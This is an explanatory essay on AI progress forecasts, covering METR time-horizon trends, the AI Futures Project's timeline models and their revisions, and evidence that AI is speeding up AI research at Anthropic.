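METR's 2025 paper compared several curves with its data and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The data ended in March 2025, and progress has been faster since. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. It forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, arguing that companies can't keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, once this training takes up a sizable share of their computing budget.

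Some of the acceleration may be an artifact of the measurements, as Lee suggests. Fithian's result offers one possible explanation, because the best models were passing through the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in 2023 and 2024. But this can't explain the growth beyond that stretch. The best horizon METR had measured rose from about 1 hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every 102 days.

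Other forecasters expect the line to bend further upwards. They argue that longer tasks eventually stop requiring new skills. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may involve learning to plan, but someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon would then reach a work month only about six weeks earlier than under steady doubling, but it would reach a 2,000-hour work year about seven months earlier. It would become infinite after 40 months. Whether the line bends therefore has little effect on near-term dates but can almost entirely determine the dates for very capable AI.

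It's hard to tell from the shape of a curve whether AI progress is steady or explosive, because the shape depends on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. For example, of the two measures in this section, the best models' ECI scores have risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, while their time horizons have grown exponentially.

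Defenders of extrapolation can reply that the trend has predicted progress better than the people who expected it to slow. When METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post called it strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which showed 4 hours by the end of that year. The commenter couldn't see how any model would achieve an eightfold improvement over GPT-5 in time. No model reached 4 hours in 2025, but by Naam's figure, Mythos Preview did early in 2026, only a few months behind the curve.

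Extrapolation has also been too cautious. *Think Fast* measured time horizons for models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning first. From data up to April 2026, it made a median prediction that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

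This record is a good reason to distrust a forecast that progress is about to stop, unless the forecaster gives a specific cause. It is weaker evidence that the trend will continue for another five doublings, because the steep part covers less than three years and forecasters who expect a slowdown do give a specific cause.

### Is 50% success enough?

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that unreliability is the main weakness of current AI. METR also reports 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons, because measuring those would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends on its tasks.

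Reliability matters less when work is easy to check. In mathematics, for example, Lean rejects bad proofs and the model can try again. But retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would give a 97% chance of at least one success. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so more attempts wouldn't have helped with those.

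Repeated attempts help even less when mistakes are hard to notice. If a project has ten consecutive steps and the model does each one correctly 80% of the time, the project will succeed only about 11% of the time unless someone catches the errors. Research in most fields is closer to such a project than to proving a theorem in Lean, so the 80% column in the first table is the better guide, though it may still be too generous.

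### Do software tasks stand for research?

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score the answers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes the tasks so unrealistic that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He draws on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. For example, the tasks involve no cooperation or competition with other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

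METR agrees with much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. It also says a two-hour task is one that a new hire with little background knowledge could do in two hours, and that someone familiar with the project may need much less time. In other areas, including self-driving and computer use, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because the evidence suggests that the rate of progress carries over to other work better than the horizon does.

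AI companies have recently started to publish results from their own research, which provide a more direct test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied a lot by type of work. In one breakdown, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models.

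Naam uses company data to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Horizons derived from the ECI are 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the gap arises because METR uses people who are new to the project. An expert might be as much as ten times faster, but accounting for this would still leave the ECI horizons three or four times as long.

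If real work improved as fast as benchmark results, a 33-fold gap would put it about five doublings behind, or 15 to 20 months at recent rates. Naam thinks the delay will be longer because the gap is growing. A rough calculation from OpenAI's figures suggests that he is right about the 80% horizon but not about the 50% horizon. A logistic curve through the two March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The October figures give a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

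The calculation uses only two points for each curve, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate progress. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that 50% and 80% horizons will rise together outside METR's tests, as the more demanding forecasts require.

METR has also tried to measure open-ended research directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contestants spend about $2,500 worth of work on each 1% improvement in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and looked for the budget above which humans get more improvement for the money. That budget was about $3,300 for the best model and zero for some others. Because the test has no pass mark,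 it can show whether an agent keeps making progress as the budget grows, and these agents soon fell behind humans. However, stronger models have come out since METR tested models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The November evaluations included work that depends more on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether the model succeeded. It's harder to use for teaching models to choose a research direction, because it may take months or years to find out whether the choice was good. A forecaster who extends the software trend to superhuman research assumes either that models that get better at checkable tasks will also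 develop good judgement, or that companies will find another way to train it.

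## How do models of AI-driven research arrive at dates such as 2027?

A trend line through time horizons doesn't account for the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, and it can't be used to predict when AI will have good research judgement. Some forecasters therefore model AI research itself. They estimate how much AI systems will help to build their successors and simulate what happens as that help grows. The AI Futures Project is the best case to study because it regularly revises its dates and pays people who find mistakes in its published models. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after a public break with OpenAI in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

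### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent the same year. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. His median had moved to 2028 by the time they published.

A forecast published with the story estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder (SC). An SC can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. This is a stricter milestone than the automated coder in the project's later work, which only has to replace the coding staff.

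The forecasters used two methods. The first, time-horizon extension, starts from METR's results, which put the best models' 80% horizon at about 15 minutes in early 2025. Each forecaster chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need and worked out when the trend would reach it. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, and Lifland chose 10 years because METR's tasks are easier than real work in some ways. They added a few months for the AI to become cheap enough, then shortened the total because they expected AI to speed up research along the way. They ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gave a spread of dates.

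The second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would reach the top of the benchmark, then added the time needed to get from there to an AI that can handle real work at the best company. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original project, predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in the early 2030s, several years later than Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate from the same method.

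In the time-horizon method, the shape of the curve matters a great deal. The forecasters gave a 45% weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀, then n doublings take:

T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The central estimate of T₀, the initial doubling time, was 4.5 months. Going from 15 minutes of work to Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months takes about 10 doublings, and going to Lifland's threshold of 10 years takes about 16. Steady doubling would take 45 months to reach Jurkovic's threshold and 73 months to reach Lifland's. The superexponential curve takes 29 and 37 months, so it reaches Lifland's threshold less than eight months after Jurkovic's, even though Lifland's is 80 times as long. These figures don't yet include any speed-up from AI.

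The milestones after the superhuman coder are the superhuman AI researcher, the superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up. A reader defending the scenario on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimated that the first gap would take perhaps five years of unassisted human work. If AI made research five times as fast, that work would take one year. Each new milestone raises the speed-up, so the later gaps can take only months.

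### titotal's critique and the project's reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code and wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which argues that the model has a questionable structure and little empirical support. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

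titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. The forecasters had fixed the 10% reduction without allowing for any uncertainty in it, and their reasons for choosing it were weak. One reason was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this implies slower progress, because older models were ready well before their release dates and the true trend is therefore less steep than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was the argument that longer tasks eventually stop requiring new skills. titotal doubted this, since an amateur can do many week-long jobs by following tutorials, while a year-long job may require years of experience.

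The AI Futures Project conceded that its reasoning was underdeveloped, but said it should have given the superexponential curve more weight, not less. An AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. This is a good argument that the trend must bend upwards at some point if such an AI is ever to exist, but it doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

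The curve also becomes infinite after T₀ / 0.1, or 45 months, however capable AI is at the start. If the best models in 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, they would need 36 more doublings than the real models to reach Lifland's threshold, but under the formula they would reach it only eight months later. A Reddit user tried this starting value in the full simulation, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because many of the simulated runs used the ordinary exponential. titotal accepts that the curve might still be a fair approximation over a short period. The project defends infinite horizons but doesn't explain why the date of reaching them should depend so little on what AI can do today.

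titotal further complained that the write-up contained almost no equations and misrepresented parts of the code. The most important error was in how the code estimated AI's effect on research speed between the present and the superhuman coder. Running the model backwards exposed the problem, because it implied implausible speed-ups in the past and fitted METR's earlier data badly. The project accepted that this was a bug, and fixing it would have moved the median about nine months later. It also accepted that it had combined the parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps method badly. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fitted the past much better and the exponential fitted it worse. The project called the good fit lucky, since nobody had checked it before publication.

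That bug alone shifted the forecast by nine months. After the team fixed all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few it had noticed itself, Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project considers corrections of this size normal in a young field. They are also a reason to give little weight to one-year differences in its forecasts.

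titotal's last major point was that many different curves fit METR's data. The project agreed, and later work bears this out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to past results and tested how well each predicted data it hadn't used. On METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of separate straight lines. For time horizons this means steady exponential growth that switched to a faster rate, and not a curve that keeps bending. But curves that flatten out have done badly too. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted a slowdown to METR's data, and the next model released beat their prediction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*.

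titotal declined to offer a rival model, on the grounds that it would be just as shaky, and advised people to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about whether AI will transform work before the degree pays off. He is right that an explicit model is easier to correct than a hunch, and titotal's own critique is good evidence of that.

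### The three stages of the December 2025 model

The project replaced the model in December 2025. The new one measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It simulates AI research in three stages.

1. **Automating coding.** The model extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. It then adjusts the arrival date for slower growth in chips, money and staff, which would delay it, and for AI's help with research, which would bring it forward.
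2. **Automating research taste.** Faster coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but somebody still has to choose good ones. This stage lasts until AI matches the best human researcher's taste and becomes a superhuman AI researcher. It goes faster if AI already has good taste when it finishes automating coding, and slower if the company runs short of computing power for experiments.
3. **The feedback loop.** AI now does all the research, and better AI does better research. At the same time, good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes less time than the last.

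Under Lifland's central estimates, if improvements in research taste alone drove the third stage, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations. Even without that acceleration, growth in computing power can bring AI to superintelligence, but more slowly.

Some of the inputs come from data, such as METR's measurements of past time horizons and figures for past growth in computing power. The AI Futures Project has only indirect evidence for how fast research taste improves, drawn from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other skills. It relies on judgement for the time horizon that an automated coder needs, how much the trend bends, and much of the effect of partial automation. Kokotajlo wondered whether an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one month or 100 years.

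These judgements can matter more than the data. When Kokotajlo replaced his superexponential curve with an exponential one and changed nothing else, his date for an automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months, the date moved back to 2030.

The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. For the superexponential version, where the difference was five years, the project traced it to four changes:

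- It gave AI a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated, which added about two years. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research, and it also contained the bug that titotal found.
- It expected slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff, which added about a year.
- It counted computing power for experiments as an input to research, which added another year.
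- It updated other estimates, which added about a year. Slower growth in 80% time horizons than the team had expected accounted for 0.6 years of this.

Most of the delay therefore came from correcting the model rather than from new information about AI. Newspaper coverage could easily give the opposite impression. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the revision as a delay to a "doom timeline" and quoted Kokotajlo saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

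The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. Lifland's version gave late 2030 for an automated coder, and he moved this to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had similarly moved the old model's date from December 2028 to 2030, and he now thinks 2030 was the better estimate.

### How the dates moved in 2026

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again, partly because Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold a year and AI company researchers stood by their early predictions.

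In August Lifland and colleagues added two ways to estimate when coding would be automated, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. They prefer uplift because they have a better idea of what level of it would correspond to an automated coder. A simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI gives no help, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts automated coding in May 2028.

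The forecast date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of about 4 in a survey that April, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029. The three full methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging.

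The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the probability of a speed-up that large was under 4%.

The forecasters responded by keeping only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because this ruled out many of the runs with the fastest growth. They compared the result with simpler methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of their own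 productivity gave mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but most of them use METR's report or Anthropic's data, so an error in either could affect several of them.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder or similar | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
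| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates are medians, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The project's other forecasters also expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 comes from the same update.

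Comparing different milestones in the table can hide a revision. Kokotajlo's date for a superhuman AI researcher had moved forward by about a year, and Lifland's by about three. Kokotajlo's change is easy to miss if his November date for the researcher is compared with his August date for an automated coder, because both fall in 2027.

### Responsive to evidence, or too loose to be wrong?

Forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. A sympathetic reader will see this as forecasters changing their minds when they should. In December 2025, Kokotajlo published the conditions that would change his forecast. He would move his dates earlier if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026 or benchmark trends kept their pace, and later if revenue only doubled. He also thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. Revenue and benchmark scores then rose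 quickly, and he moved his dates earlier, as he had said he would.

A sceptic will object that the forecasts are too flexible. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so almost any outcome would have been compatible with it. A different judgement about the shape of one curve can move Kokotajlo's date by five years, which is more than any revision in the table. When the model assigned a very low probability to something that then seemed to happen, the team kept the model and selected the runs that fitted. They looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion, so they can't be sure that the selected runs fitted for the right reasons.

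The sceptic's case is strong against the dates but weaker against the model as a whole. The model made a fairly sharp prediction about how much AI would be speeding up research within three months. If METR's estimate is right, that prediction failed in November, which means the model doesn't allow every outcome. It is much less informative about the year in which AI will replace researchers, because that depends on the inputs that nobody has measured.

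Some of the movement may also come from noisy evidence. Second Thoughts notes that when the project graded its scenario early in 2026, it put AI's uplift at only 17% of the predicted level. By November it considered the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown that fast, or at least one of the estimates may be well off. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, suspects that forecasters were slow to react, and argues that they could have made much of the November update months earlier from what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

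Tom Davidson, whose economist-style models helped to shape the project's approach, drew a narrower conclusion from the same report. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers it much more likely than before that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. By his reasoning, the November evidence supports the project's date for a superhuman AI researcher better than its odds for top-expert-dominating AI.

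Even the date for the researcher depends on one uncertain number. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible. If the true figure is near 1.3, the filter kept the wrong runs, and the resulting date of February 2027 is too early.

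## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and could that speed-up feed itself?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, though nobody outside the company can say precisely how much. It is much less clear whether the speed-up can feed itself through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little or no human work.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

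The most important evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, staffing and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore had to work from Anthropic's records.

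METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models the analyst includes and how the index treats task difficulty.

| Analysis | New growth rate compared with the old one |
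|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's estimate before adding the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| A one-time jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a new trend | 1.63 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Other choices in METR's analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

According to Brinsa, most of the alternatives in the last row fit the data about equally well, so the index alone can't show whether Anthropic's progress has become 10% faster or almost three times as fast. Most of the METR team settled on twice as fast, partly because of other evidence, much of which Anthropic wouldn't let them publish.

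METR suggests the figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

How much of the change at Mythos was a jump matters because a jump happens once, while a steeper trend adds to progress every year. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was only a jump. That is harder to believe given the scores of three unreleased models, which suggest that the faster growth has lasted. These models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump and a more modest change in slope also match the data quite well together.

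METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. METR says in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that this focus could make the acceleration look larger than it is. An unusually slow period at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 could have the same effect. But some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical impact grew.

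### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If compute wasn't growing faster, something else must have been. The acceleration is more surprising without faster compute growth, because research usually has diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on computing power.

One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the current acceleration. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. METR's subjective guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic's staff disagree on the right number. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that AI sped it up by a factor of 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7, the same figure that the AI Futures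 Project used.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noting that the best models across the industry began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. These models learn to work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's progress sped up then, but Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the industry should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. By nostalgebraist's account, each company seems to have sped up only once, and Anthropic may have benefited from the new training method later.

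This is a good argument about late 2025, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part then. The two explanations differ more about later progress. A new training method would raise Anthropic's rate of progress once, whereas the gain from AI assistance should keep growing as the models improve and should also appear at other companies that use AI heavily. OpenAI's estimate of its own recent progress is only slightly above Epoch's estimate for the whole industry since late 2024. The two estimates use different versions of the index, but they give little sign of a second acceleration at OpenAI. METR's hints of a further rise at Anthropic, however, favor the AI assistance explanation. A few more models from each company should make it easier to tell which explanation is right.

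### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say that the redactions mattered to its conclusions but couldn't reveal the redacted material.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including whether it is meeting its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety rules.

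The record suggests that Anthropic wasn't seeking an impressive number, even though it was about to sell shares to the public. In April the company said that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. In August it said publicly that the speed-up hadn't yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version of the August report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. thezvi adds that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up.

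The difference between the two versions mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety rules depend partly on how much AI has accelerated the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks these models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

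METR also disclosed its own conflicts of interest. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized their redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

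Outsiders have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, though none of this suggests that it is dishonest. They can reasonably believe that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but they have much less reason to rely on the figure of 2 or the 80%.

### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's staff describe a far bigger change. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

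In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Unlike Anthropic's staff, those developers had little experience with AI tools, so the experiment casts more doubt on the size of the reported gain than on whether AI sped up the staff's work.

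Even if the staff were right about their own work, the company wouldn't progress 12 times as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why. If a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 days of the work 30 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 3, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 13 days and goes 7.7 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up can never be more than tenfold.

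Making the AI faster soon helps very little. In this example, making it another ten times faster would save fewer than three of the 13 days. Extending AI to more of the work would help far more. If AI did 99 of the original 100 days' work at the same 30-fold speed, the project would take 4.3 days, a speed-up of about 23 times.

The work that AI can't do therefore matters more as the rest speeds up. At Anthropic, there is still a lot of that work. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers, and METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. However, researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon.

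Both companies are trying to close this gap. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, but in October people still had to step in on many of its agents' research tasks, even ones that take less than a working day. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal automation figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Todd's extrapolation is difficult to check because, as Naam complains, Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed or as good as OpenAI's. The extrapolation also assumes that the last parts of the work will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, but they may well be harder, since companies tend to automate the easiest work first.

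### What eight times as much code implies

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but researchers change what they do when one kind of work becomes much faster. If AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, they may try five ideas instead of spending a week choosing the best one.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimates the effect on research with a more flexible model. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law, the amount of code could at most double, however fast AI wrote it, because researchers would have no use for more. It rose eightfold, so extra code seems able to replace some of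 the other work.

The simplest model that allows this is the Cobb–Douglas function from economics. In this case it has a short formula, in which M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding:

increase in a researcher's output = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Researchers would then get 2.7 to 3 times as much done, and this estimate hardly changes with assumptions about how easily code can replace other work. If code replaces other work poorly, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster to explain the eightfold increase in code, and that speed-up frees a lot of time for everything else. If code replaces other work easily, researchers have moved most of their time into coding, so a speed-up of about five times is enough to explain the increase.

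The estimate is weaker if the new code is worth less than the old. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early experiment, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this would cut Anthropic's increase to about 4.4 times. In a version of the model where AI helps less with important code, the correction would bring the gain per researcher down to about 2. Researchers may also be writing programs they would never have bothered with before, such as a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

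To convert researchers' output into overall progress, Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies how AI affects AI research:

speed-up of research and development = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labour is how many times faster researchers work. If computing power is unchanged, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast. To double the company's pace, they would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. The formula also helps to test the Slack polls. If researchers were really 12 times as productive, progress would be almost four times as fast, which is more than METR considers plausible.

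METR's estimate does better on the same test. If AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, researchers must be about 2.6 times as productive, which is close to the guess Kwa published in July, well before METR's estimate. This agreement makes METR's figure more believable, but the exponents are rough, and Anthropic's code output has probably grown since spring.

### When does the speed-up feed itself?

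A single speed-up brings future discoveries forward, but it doesn't necessarily lead to another. Suppose AI does all the research on improving AI, and software that is twice as good does this research twice as fast. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling in quality takes more research than the last. Whether these doublings speed up or slow down depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

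If r is exactly 1, progress is steady. Each doubling of quality takes twice as much new research as the previous one, but the software doing the research is also twice as fast, so it takes the same time. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is less than 1, it takes more. The multiplier from one doubling to the next is 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

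| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17.0 months | 20.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6.0 months | 4.2 months |

A small error in r can therefore turn a forecast of acceleration into one of gradual slowdown. The error would take a while to notice, because the second doubling time differs by less than four months between r = 0.8 and r = 1.2.

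There is little public evidence about r for today's leading AI companies. Lifland's central estimates for research taste in the AI Futures Project's model correspond to an r of about 0.8. But progress accelerated in more than a third of his simulations, so he considers the question fairly open. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be among the most useful data for estimating r, but Anthropic redacted them.

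METR has said publicly only that it saw no strong diminishing returns and no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about the bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times as it received more detailed information. Progress could continue for 12 months even if r were below 1.

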